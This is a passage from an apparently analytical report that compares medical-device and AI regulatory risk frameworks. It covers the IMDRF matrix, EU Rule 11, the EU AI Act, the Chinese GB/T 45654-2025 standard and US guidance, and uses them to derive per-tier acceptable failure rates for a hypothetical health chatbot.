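Information that serves to *treat or diagnose* leads to immediate or near-term action. Information that *drives clinical management* guides the next test or treatment. IMDRF explicitly includes triage here, along with help in using medicines safely. Information that *informs clinical management* sets out options or collects facts but does not trigger immediate or near-term action. The two factors together determine a category from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

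| Role of the information | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives management | III | II | I |
| Informs management | II | I | I |

Moving down one row or right one column lowers the category by one, to a minimum of I. Software that treats a minor ailment is therefore in the same category as software that only provides information about a deadly one. Unlike the matrices in the previous section, this one has no axis for likelihood. It also doesn't account for how many people use the software or how often it fails.

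The invented assistant's subdomains would fall into the matrix roughly as follows.

| Subdomain | Condition | Role of the information | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments and billing | none | no medical purpose | outside the matrix |
| General wellness | non-serious | inform | I |
| Medication questions | serious, treated as critical | drive | III |
| Urgent symptoms | critical | drive | III |
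| Suicide and self-harm | critical | drive | III |

IMDRF lists software for scheduling visits among its examples of software that is not a medical device, and billing has no medical purpose either. Medication questions move from serious to critical because IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical when people without medical training use the software and no specialist supports them. The chance of harm for medication questions also rose earlier in this report because no pharmacist was there to correct mistakes.

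The matrix puts medication in the same category as urgent symptoms, although a failure in urgent symptoms is twenty times as likely to cause serious harm. An evaluator who copied the categories into tiers would lose that difference. But the matrix also puts suicide and self-harm in that category, which is right for a gate and better than where the likelihood-and-severity matrix in the previous section put it.

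Some of these placements could change during a conversation. If a user asks for the signs of a stroke, a general list informs care. If the user then mentions a drooping face and the assistant recommends an ambulance, that is triage, which drives care. If the assistant instead replies that this is probably Bell's palsy and not a stroke, it has offered a diagnosis in a critical situation, which belongs in category IV. The designer of a conventional program decides in advance which of these the program can do, but a language model may do any of them unless it is restricted. The written standard for urgent symptoms should therefore specify whether the assistant may offer a diagnosis, and the tests should check that it complies.

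### How reliable the placements are

Some of IMDRF's worked examples are hard to reconcile with its definitions. IMDRF puts an insulin-dose calculator for diabetic patients in category II, as an aid to treatment in a serious condition. Under the note on lay users, the calculator would belong in category III unless a professional supports the patient, and the example doesn't mention one. A program that predicts the risk of stroke or heart disease is in category II under the criterion for informing care in a critical condition, but the explanation describes a condition that is not normally time-critical. Sound therapy for tinnitus is in category III as treatment for a serious condition, even though the example describes the treatment tinnitus needs as minor.

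IMDRF puts software that collects breathing measurements and symptom diaries to anticipate an asthma episode in category I. Most of the dangerous errors that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in ChatGPT Health's emergency cases involved asthma. IMDRF rates software by its purpose, and keeping a diary is a different purpose from deciding whether someone can wait two days to see a doctor. So an evaluator who looked up "asthma" in a list of device examples and used that category would put an emergency in the lowest tier.

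Even the framework itself includes examples that are open to dispute, so an evaluator should expect colleagues to place the same subdomain differently. It would help to have two or three clinicians place each one separately and then discuss only the disagreements. The framework is more useful for this discussion than for settling the result. A clinician can tell from a transcript whether an answer drives a decision or just informs it, while asking "how risky is this?" tends to produce a number with no explanation.

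A category also doesn't determine how much testing to do. IMDRF states that its categories don't imply particular regulatory controls. FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces the matrix, but the binding classes for US manufacturers are still I, II and III. Setting the requirements for a category is a separate step from defining it, and the same is true of tiers.

### What the 2025 document added

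By the 2020s, regulators in different countries used the term "software as a medical device" differently, and the 2014 matrix had never covered software built into hardware. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) covers both kinds. It gives manufacturers a much longer list of features to describe before anyone assigns a class. The features are grouped under the medical problem, the context of use, the software's function and the way the software changes.

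Several of these features matter for a chatbot and are missing from the matrix. One is autonomy, which ranges from software whose output a person considers before deciding to software that affects care with nobody intervening. The health assistant looks like the first kind because the user decides what to do, but that user is a patient and no clinician sees the answer. IMDRF suggests describing autonomy separately with respect to clinical users, which would make the clinician's absence clear. Another is how well the audience can follow the software's reasoning, and a large language model would usually fall at the unexplained end of that range. The list also covers who controls updates and how widely each one applies, which matters because a faulty update to a model on the company's own servers can reach every user on the same day.

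IMDRF also widened its definition of harm to include "reduction of effectiveness" as well as injury. Effectiveness can fall when information is incorrect, late or absent, so a tool that makes a decision worse counts as harmful even before anyone is hurt. The definition fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that most severe errors were omissions.

The 2025 document leaves the nine cells of the matrix unchanged. The European pharmaceutical industry federation, EFPIA (2024), commented that some people had read the draft as a replacement, and it asked for a sentence ruling that out. The final text contains one. IMDRF doesn't state how much any of the new features should raise or lower a category, and it warns against using them as a checklist. For an evaluator of an AI system, they are most useful as reasons to revise the estimated chance of harm. If the assistant gains the power to order a prescription,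 its autonomy has changed, and someone should estimate the chance of harm again before keeping it in the same tier.

### Europe's Rule 11

European law sorts medical devices into four risk classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves, but from class IIa upwards an independent organization called a notified body has to assess the device. Moving software from class I to IIa therefore adds the cost and delay of an outside assessment.

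Rule 11 of the Medical Devices Regulation sets the class for software. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, quotes its main provision, which puts software that supplies information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions in class IIa by default. The software is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible decline. A separate provision covers software that monitors the body, and all other software is in class I.

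The rule's literal wording bases the class on the worst result that a decision "may cause", and almost any medical decision may cause a death in some patient. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national regulators, issued guidance in 2019 that ties the rule to IMDRF's matrix. In the guidance, the critical column becomes III, IIb and IIa from top to bottom, the serious column becomes IIb, IIa and IIa, and every cell in the non-serious column becomes IIa. The assistant's three high-stakes subdomains would be in class IIb under this table, but arguably in class III under the rule's literal wording. General wellness would move from IMDRF's lowest category to class IIa if it had a medical purpose.

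The guidance thus assigned no cell of the matrix to class I. This is a large part of why manufacturers complain about Rule 11, and why the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to change it. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, Commission official Al Khayat said the change was meant to match the class more closely to clinical risk, keep software with little effect on patients out of a high class, and follow the Forum's matrix. Al Khayat also called it "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

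Readers of the proposal disagree about what its wording would do. Roy, a speaker at the MedCon conference quoted by RAPS (2026), said the change would put software in class I by default, with several exceptions, and asked why, since most such software is now in class IIa or above. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concluded that almost all medical software would still be in class IIa at least. Both could be right, because a default of class I changes little if the exceptions cover nearly all software. How much they cover depends on words such as "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing", which COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* criticizes as too open to interpretation. COCIR represents manufacturers, who would gain from lower classes, but its complaint would hold for anyone applying the rule.

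The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the European Union's progress report *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) recorded in June that member states broadly supported it, though several worried about the combined effect of so many simplifications. On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted on its version, which largely kept the Commission's text with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, objected that exemptions from the EU's AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, so it has an interest too. As of June, Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027.

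Whatever happens to the proposal, the trouble with Rule 11 shows why an evaluator should set tiers by the likelihood of harm as well as its severity. If a tier depends on the worst conceivable harm, nearly every medical subdomain ends up in the top tier, and the tiers no longer help anyone decide where to spend effort. Wellness advice can kill, for instance when the assistant mistakes early cancer for tiredness, but it stays in a lower tier in the example because the chance of harm is 1 in 100,000.

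### Safety classes for the software itself

A device's class determines its route to market. IEC 62304, a separate international standard for how engineers build the software inside a device, has its own three safety classes.

| Class | Worst harm if the software fails | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury, or measures outside the software keep the risk acceptable | Planning, written requirements, testing of the whole system, control of changes |
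| B | Injury that is not serious | Adds a documented architecture, and tests of the individual units and of how they work together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Adds a detailed design for every unit and stricter criteria for accepting each one |

The manufacturer sets the class by assuming that the software will fail and considering what would happen, so it can't lower the class by arguing that the code is good. It can count protection from outside the software, so a pharmacist's check could lower the class of a medication function. The harm chance in the running example also assumes that a failure has occurred. Separating the chance of failure from the chance that a failure causes harm prevents a common mistake, in which a team sees good early results for urgent symptoms, decides that the subdomain is low-risk, and cuts the tests that would have shown whether the results were luck.

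Most of the extra work in classes B and C goes into design and checking small parts, rather than more tests of the finished product. The reason, which IMDRF treats as generally accepted in its 2014 document, is that testing alone can't establish that software is safe. This part of the standard is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can write a detailed design for the portion of a neural network that answers questions about insulin, or test that portion on its own. Evaluators therefore have to rely more on testing the whole model and on safeguards around it, such as a filter that detects mentions of an overdose.

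IEC 62304 also gives each part of a software system the class of the whole system, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower one by showing that the part is separate enough not to cause the more serious failures. In the health assistant, a program that looks up a bill in a database could qualify for a lower class. But if the same model writes the answers on billing and on chest pain, its developers can't claim this separation, because retraining the model to be briefer about bills might also make it briefer about chest pain. The two subdomains can still have different numbers of tests, but any change to the shared model should trigger new tests in the highest tier, even if the change was meant to improve billing answers.

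### Whether a class predicts harm

It is hard to judge a system of risk classes by counting injuries or recalls in each class. A higher class brings stricter testing, and if that testing works, dangerous devices will cause fewer injuries than they would have otherwise. Perfect controls would eliminate the difference in harm between classes, even though that difference was the reason for the controls. A low class with many recalls might contain devices whose risks regulators underestimated, or it might just contain many devices.

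The same problem will arise once the assistant's tiers have been in use for a year. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1% for urgent symptoms and 2% for wellness. At those rates, urgent symptoms still causes ten times as much serious harm, with 0.5 cases a month compared with 0.05 for wellness. The lower failure rate is therefore a poor reason to move testing effort to wellness, though someone will propose it. The rate may also be low only because of the extra testing. A fairer check on the tiers would examine individual failures to see how often each kind led to harm, since the tiers are based on an estimate of that frequency.

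### Purposes that nobody declared

All these systems start from the device's intended purpose, which IMDRF defines as the manufacturer's objective intent, as reflected in its specifications, instructions and other information. That purpose determines both the device's risk class and the tests it needs. For example, the manufacturer of a program intended to measure moles doesn't have to show that it can interpret X-rays.

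In the 2025 document, IMDRF asks for specific statements and advises against open-ended ones. A good statement covers the medical purpose, the disease, the patients, the users, the setting, the people who should not use the software, and the software's inputs and outputs. For a general health assistant, most of these entries would read "any" or "anyone", which gives an evaluator nothing to test against. It is possible to write a specific statement for one subdomain at a time. For urgent symptoms, it might specify adults describing new symptoms at home, with no clinician present, who need to know how soon to seek care. It would exclude people who are already unconscious, but the tests would still have to include a relative typing on behalf of an unconscious person, because that will happen even if the statement doesn't allow it.

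Relying on a stated purpose also creates a loophole, because a company can declare that its chatbot is not for medical use and people will still ask it about their chest pain. The disclaimer may matter in law, but it doesn't change the chance of harm. IMDRF partly addresses this in its 2014 framework by telling manufacturers to match their development process to reasonably foreseeable use as well as to the intended purpose. For an assistant with a million conversations a month, most foreseeable use is already on record. An evaluator should define the subdomains by what users do, and treat the company's statement as one more source.

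US law still depends heavily on purpose. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including administrative software for health facilities and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Most of the assistant's billing and wellness conversations would probably qualify. The Act's exemption for decision support covers only software for health professionals who can review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so it would not cover the other three subdomains, where the user is a patient. The Act predates the wide use of generative AI and makes no special provision for it. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed devices based on generative AI in November 2024, and their use in mental health a year later. A company that sells a general chatbot and makes no medical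 claims can still argue that it isn't selling a device, even if its chatbot answers the same questions as a product the FDA would review.

A product's riskiest use usually decides its class. IMDRF assigns software that covers several conditions to the highest category that applies, and European law has a similar rule. This protects patients when a manufacturer sells one program for a set of related purposes. Applying the rule to the whole assistant would subject 600,000 conversations a month about appointments and bills to the requirements meant for chest pain. The company would then have a strong reason to argue for a lower class for the whole product, contrary to the rule's purpose.

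The Cures Act instead bars the FDA from regulating a mixed product's exempt functions as devices, but lets it assess how they affect the safety of the device functions when it reviews those. An evaluator can divide the assistant in the same way if someone also tests the connections between the parts. The most important connection is the component that sorts conversations into subdomains. Suppose 60 users a month start by asking about a bill and then mention chest pain, and the assistant keeps discussing the bill every time. If each failure has a 1 in 50 chance of causing serious harm, this would cause 1.2 serious harms a month, as many as a 1% failure rate across all 120,000 medication conversations. The sorting component therefore belongs in the highest tier, even though most of the conversations it sorts are about billing.

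## How AI laws and standards sort uses by risk

Device regulators can often look up a type of device and find its class. Lawmakers writing rules for AI have to cover hiring, credit and policing as well as medicine, and many of the products are only a few years old. Most AI rules still sort systems by their purpose, as device law does, but they differ in how much they specify about testing. The European Union lets companies choose the numbers for their tests, while a Chinese national standard sets a minimum number of test questions for each kind of risk.

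### The four levels of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. The Act prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. High-risk systems must meet a long list of requirements before companies may sell them. A third group is subject to transparency rules. For example, a company that runs a chatbot must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves almost all other systems unregulated.

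An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. These laws include the medical device regulation. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring people's credit or triaging patients in emergency healthcare.

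Either route could apply to the invented health assistant. If it counts as a medical device in class IIa or above, a notified body has to assess it, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. Software in device class I usually avoids the product route, so the dispute over Rule 11 affects a company's duties under both laws. Whether Annex III covers the assistant is less clear, because it mentions triage alongside the dispatch of ambulances, which may not include a chatbot advising people at home to call an ambulance.

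Like device law, the Act classifies the whole system by its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a company presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. An exclusion in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertising promotes the excluded use.

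One prohibition depends on how a system behaves as well as on its purpose. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The provider of a general image generator therefore needs to test its safeguards to know whether the product is legal. The law doesn't specify how often the safeguards may fail.

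### The Article 6(3) exemption

Some uses on the Annex III list are harmless in practice. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The text in the European Commission's *Article 6* leads a provider through these steps:

1. Check which route applies. The exemption is only for systems on the Annex III list, so a system that is high-risk through product law can't use it.
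2. Check for profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.
3. Check whether the system meets at least one of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it, or prepare for an assessment.
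4. Document the reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give the documentation to the authorities if they ask.

In a hospital where nurses judge the urgency of patients' messages, software that copies patients' dates of birth into a form performs a narrow procedural task. A program that corrects the spelling in a nurse's finished notes improves completed work, and one that translates messages before a nurse reads them performs a preparatory task. Software that checks a year of past decisions for inconsistent ratings could meet the condition on patterns. But software that suggests an urgency level would be unlikely to qualify, because the nurse may follow the suggestion. It may also fail at the second step, since European data protection law counts automated evaluation of a person's health as profiling.

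Splitting a triage system into several modest-looking parts may not keep it from being classed as high-risk. According to *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission reads the four conditions for exemption narrowly and doesn't allow them for parts of a larger system that materially influences a decision. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that human involvement doesn't by itself take a system off the high-risk list.

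Providers apply all these steps themselves. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) describes the exemption as a self-declaration. The 2026 amendments simplified the registration form but kept the duty to register, so the authorities can at least see who has claimed the exemption.

### Testing duties and dates

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose. Providers must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy.

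Defining thresholds in advance prevents a company from looking at its results and then choosing a limit the system already meets. But neither article gives a number. The company behind the health assistant could allow a 5% failure rate for urgent symptoms if it could persuade an authority that this was appropriate. At that rate, failures on urgent symptoms would cause 25 serious harms a month. The articles also don't explicitly require separate thresholds for separate subjects, such as billing and chest pain.

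Technical standards might eventually supply more detail. A company that follows a harmonized standard, one the EU has officially published for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

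This delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. The main dates are now as follows.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | February 2, 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 |
| Most other rules, including most transparency duties | August 2, 2026 |
| Prohibition on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
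| High-risk systems on the Annex III list | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| High-risk systems under product law | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. This could help the maker of a machine that stays the same for ten years, but a company that replaces the model behind its health assistant every few months will probably lose the exemption quickly.

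### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms that could spread through society. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show how they do this. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess at least four such risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

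For each risk, the provider defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. For example, one tier might begin where a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the current model has reached, so the provider has to define a more dangerous level before it has a model that reaches it. If tiers don't suit a risk, the provider may use other criteria. It must also explain how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests.

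The Code calls for evaluations with *internal validity* (the result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test), *external validity* (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Evaluators must also try hard to bring out abilities that a model doesn't show at first. Between full evaluations, providers can use lighter checks, such as automated tests. The Code doesn't specify sample sizes or failure rates.

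The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them need enough money, staff, information and computing power. Separating ownership from assurance lets someone outside the responsible team question its ratings.

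A wrong answer about asthma isn't a systemic risk, so the Code's tiers would not sort the health assistant's subdomains. The company could still follow the Code's procedure by writing down each subdomain's tier and release criterion before seeing any results, and using the upper bound would already give it a kind of safety margin. However, following the Code doesn't create a presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested a harmonized standard for these models.

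### Test counts in the Chinese standard

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, may be the clearest official example of test counts that differ by subject. It took effect on November 1, 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 types of risk and describes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Each type needs a minimum of 50 or 20 questions, depending on its group.

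| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions per type | Upper bound if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism | 8 | 50 | 5.8% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 5.8% |
| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 13.9% |
| Violating other people's rights, including endangering their health | 7 | 20 | 13.9% |
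| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 13.9% |

The standard does not include the upper bounds in the last column. A model that fails 5.8% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 50 independent questions in a row, and one that fails 13.9% of the time has the same chance of passing 20.

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, which leaves at least 870 for the provider to distribute. The provider could add hundreds of medical questions but doesn't have to. The minimum is higher for occupational discrimination than for endangering someone's health, so the counts reflect the Chinese authorities' priorities rather than the chance that a failure will kill someone.

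The assessment can be weaker than these counts suggest, because it needs only 1,000 questions, drawn at random from the bank. With a bank of the minimum size, a type with 20 questions would contribute about 10. If all 10 passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 26%. At that rate, the invented assistant would cause about 130 serious harms a month in urgent symptoms. If the questions are designed to provoke unsafe answers, the rate in ordinary use could be much lower, but the test wouldn't show by how much.

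The standard also doesn't require a model to pass each type separately. It requires at least 90% of all sampled answers to be free of the 31 risks, both when people check them and when software does. A model could fail every question on nine of the types with the lower minimum, or about 90 questions out of 1,000, and still pass the assessment with about 91% if it passed everything else. The minimums ensure that every type appears in the bank, but the pooled pass rate has the same weakness as the health assistant's average score.

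A separate part of the assessment checks whether the model refuses too often or too rarely. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and assessors sample at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. An evaluator of a health assistant could similarly limit how often it underrates emergencies and how often it sends people with minor complaints to hospital.

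The required question counts appear in an appendix of reference methods, while the 90% pass rate is in the main text. The main text also requires safeguards suited to the level of risk for medical information and psychological counseling, but it doesn't require more questions or a higher pass rate for these uses.

### High-impact AI and "baseline plus" in the United States

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget defined AI used by federal agencies as *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health or safety. Its memorandum lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing and treating patients. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. It must then monitor the system, arrange human oversight and give affected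 people a way to appeal.

The "principal basis" test is similar to the device framework's distinction between driving and informing a decision. If a federal veterans' hospital adopted the health assistant, its advice on urgent symptoms would probably be high-impact, but its answers about opening hours would not. The same advice on a private insurer's website would be outside the category. Agencies decide which of their uses qualify, and the memorandum doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

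A broader American proposal appears in *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. One commenting organization, Guardian Assembly, suggested a "baseline plus" approach, in which all AI models and applications meet a basic standard and riskier ones have additional obligations. NTIA agreed that tiers help match obligations to risk but didn't define the tiers or the tests for each.

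The baseline is useful because evaluators sometimes put a subdomain in the wrong tier. Without any tests of general wellness, nobody will notice if the assistant starts advising people with unexplained weight loss to eat more. Even a small baseline test could reveal a frequent failure of this kind. The EU's lowest risk level has no comparable testing requirement.

### What the schemes leave to the evaluator

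| Scheme | What is classified | Who classifies it | Numerical threshold or process |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An AI system and its intended purpose | The provider applies the law, and authorities supervise | Process, with thresholds the provider sets |
| Code of Practice | A model's level on each systemic risk | The provider | Process, with measurable tiers the provider defines |
| Chinese standard | Types of unsafe content | The authors of the standard | Minimum question counts and pass rates |
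| US high-impact AI | An agency's use of AI | The agency | Process |
| "Baseline plus" | Models and applications | Not specified | Not specified |

The Chinese standard sets numerical requirements, but they aren't based on the chance of serious harm. The European and American schemes are based more on the consequences of failure, but they leave the numbers to the provider or the agency. None of them specifies how many tests the health assistant's evaluator should run on insulin questions or how many failures to accept. An evaluator can set a separate minimum for each subject, as in the Chinese standard, and define thresholds in advance, as in the EU scheme, but has to work out the figures from the harm at stake.

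### The dispute over fixed lists

A list of high-risk uses is crude because it takes little account of how often a system fails or who might catch the error. A hospital triage tool may be on the list even if nurses check every result, while the provider of a general chatbot that gives similar advice to millions of people may be able to argue that the chatbot isn't. In 2026, the European Union narrowed the AI Act's definition of "safety component" because the old one could classify systems as high-risk without good reason. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

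Companies can also game a list. A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk rules has good reason to call its software "preparatory", and it decides first whether that label is accurate. Teams inside a company can do the same. If wellness questions need 50 tests and medication questions need 1,000, a team in a hurry may classify herbal supplements as wellness, even though some interact dangerously with prescription drugs.

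The main defense of lists is that they are predictable and easier to enforce. A company can check Annex III before it spends money on a product. If a regulator finds a tool for sorting job applications on the market without the required documents, it doesn't first have to prove how likely the tool is to hurt someone. Case-by-case estimates are also easy to manipulate. Changing the estimated chance of harm for urgent symptoms from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 could move the subdomain down a tier, and an outsider would have trouble showing that the new figure was wrong. By contrast, anyone who claims the Article 6(3) exemption, even improperly, has to register the system and keep a written justification that an authority can request.

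The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, has been less predictable than its defenders might hope. The Commission missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on the list and released only a draft, in May. The draft has 451 numbered paragraphs and isn't binding. Lists also go out of date, although the Act requires a yearly review of Annex III and lets the Commission add uses under certain conditions.

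For an evaluator, a short list of high-risk subjects works best as a minimum. The health assistant's company could put chest pain, suicidal intent and insulin doses in the highest tier, however unlikely anyone thinks harm is. It could still move other subjects up based on estimates of how likely harm is. Moving a listed subject down would require changing the list, with approval from someone outside the team that wants to release the product.

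## Setting an acceptable failure rate for each tier

The laws and standards above mostly leave the company to decide how often its health assistant may fail. In the running example, urgent symptoms share the top tier with suicide and self-harm, because a failure in either has a 1 in 50 chance of causing serious harm. Medication questions make up the middle tier. General wellness is one low tier, and appointments and billing is another. The company can derive most of its acceptable failure rates from two decisions about how much serious harm it will accept.

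### A cap per conversation and a cap per month

One decision is how much risk a single user may face. Suppose the company accepts at most one serious harm per 50,000 conversations in any subdomain. The risk in a conversation is the failure rate times the harm chance, so the highest acceptable failure rate is

cap per conversation ÷ harm chance.

For medication questions, 1/50,000 ÷ 1/1,000 gives 2%. For urgent symptoms and for suicide and self-harm, 1/50,000 ÷ 1/50 gives 0.1%.

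This cap doesn't depend on how many people use each subdomain. At these limits, answers to medication questions would cause 2.4 serious harms a month, compared with 0.5 for urgent symptoms and 0.1 for suicide and self-harm. Most of the harm would come from the middle tier, and a company that monitored only its top tier would miss it.

The company therefore also caps the total, at 0.6 serious harms a month in any subdomain. The highest failure rate under this cap is

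cap per month ÷ (conversations a month × harm chance).

For medication, that is 0.6 ÷ (120,000 × 1/1,000), or 0.5%. Each subdomain has to meet whichever limit is stricter.

| Subdomain | Limit from the cap per conversation | Limit from the cap per month | Acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments and billing | none | none | 5%, for quality |
| General wellness | none | 24% | 5%, for quality |
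| Medication questions | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Urgent symptoms | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The monthly cap alone would not be enough. Because few people have conversations about suicide and self-harm, the cap would allow a failure rate of 0.6% in them. Each of these people would then face a risk of about 1 in 8,300, six times what the company accepts for anyone else.

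Neither cap gives a sensible limit for the low tiers. Even if every wellness conversation failed, the risk per conversation would be only 1 in 100,000. The monthly cap would allow an assistant that got almost a quarter of these conversations wrong, and nobody would want to use it. The 5% limit is therefore a judgment about quality, and it still allows 30,000 failed conversations a month about appointments and bills.

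The monthly cap gets stricter as traffic grows. If traffic doubled, the limit for medication would fall to 0.25% and the limit for urgent symptoms to 0.06%. Preventing a given share of failures would then prevent twice as much harm, so it would be worth spending more on, even though each user's risk would be unchanged and twice as many people would be getting help.

A cap for each subdomain also creates a loophole. If the company split medication questions into two equal subdomains, each would get its own allowance of 0.6 serious harms, and the limit for both would rise to 1%. To avoid this, the new subdomains should share the old allowance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, mentions "risk budgets" of this general kind as one benefit of putting numbers on risk.

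Some risk managers may accept an added risk if other risks fall by as much or more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes this principle, called "globally at least equivalent". The gates in the example rule it out, because a safer medication service doesn't help a user in crisis who gets a worse answer than before.

If every subdomain failed exactly as often as its limit allows, the assistant would cause about 1.3 serious harms a month, or 16 a year. The arithmetic keeps the limits consistent with each other, but someone still has to decide whether that total is acceptable and choose the caps.

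### How older fields choose their numbers

The best-known scale comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failure conditions in large airplanes by their effects and sets an allowed probability for each class. The figures below, from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), are averages per flight hour.

| Class | Typical effect on people | Allowed probability, roughly |
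|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion |

These are limits per hour of use, so they resemble the cap per conversation. The FAA also defines the classes in words, based on total use. It does not expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur during the combined operational life of all airplanes of a given type. The two definitions are roughly consistent. If 1,000 airplanes each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a failure condition with a probability of 1 in 1 billion per hour would have about a 9% chance of ever occurring.

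An evaluator can use the same method, setting the allowed probability from the severity before anyone knows how the design performs, but can't simply copy these numbers. A failed conversation usually endangers one person, so the nearest class is "hazardous". Applying that class's limit of 1 in 10 million to each conversation would limit failures on urgent symptoms to 1 in 200,000, and showing that by testing would take about 600,000 conversations without a failure. The units also differ, and an hour of flight has little in common with a conversation about chest pain.

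The FAA treats meeting its numerical guideline for failure probability as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies. It also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be.

Industrial plants use a measure closer to the assistant's failure rate. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when tank pressure gets too high. It grades these systems by *safety integrity level*, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes as a measure based on the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system does nothing when needed. There are four levels, each about ten times stricter than the one below.

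The required level depends on how much risk the safety system has to remove. Suppose the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously once in ten years, and the operator will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years. The shut-off can then fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The company did a similar calculation for urgent symptoms, dividing a tolerable risk by the chance that a failure leads to harm.

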